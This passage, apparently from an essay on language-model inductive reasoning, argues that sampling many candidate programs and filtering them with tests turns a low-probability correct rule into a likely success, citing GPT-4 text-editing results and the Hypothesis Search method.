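We could also take these results as evidence that the model supplies the candidates that make explicit search possible. On a set of text-editing tasks, GPT-4 solved 94.3% with eight programs per task and two rounds of revision, while a specialised search system solved 74.8% with 50,000 candidates. *Hypothesis Search* compares its method to importance sampling, which draws samples from a convenient distribution and reweights them to match the one you want. Here the samples come from the language model, and the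 reweighting is close to all or nothing because programs that fit every example were almost always right.

The two explanations are compatible and probably both true. Suppose a model gives the right rule a probability of 5% after seeing the examples. If it can answer only once, it will usually be wrong. But if it samples 64 answers, there is a 96% chance that at least one is the right rule, and a test can then pick it out. The model therefore looks poor at inference when judged by its first answer, even though 5% is an excellent prior compared with typing characters at random.

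Testing therefore helps most when the model gives the right rule a low but not negligible probability. That probability was effectively zero for the SHA-256 rule, and five attempts with a perfect test did not help. It is presumably close to 100% for "add 4", so testing can improve almost nothing there.
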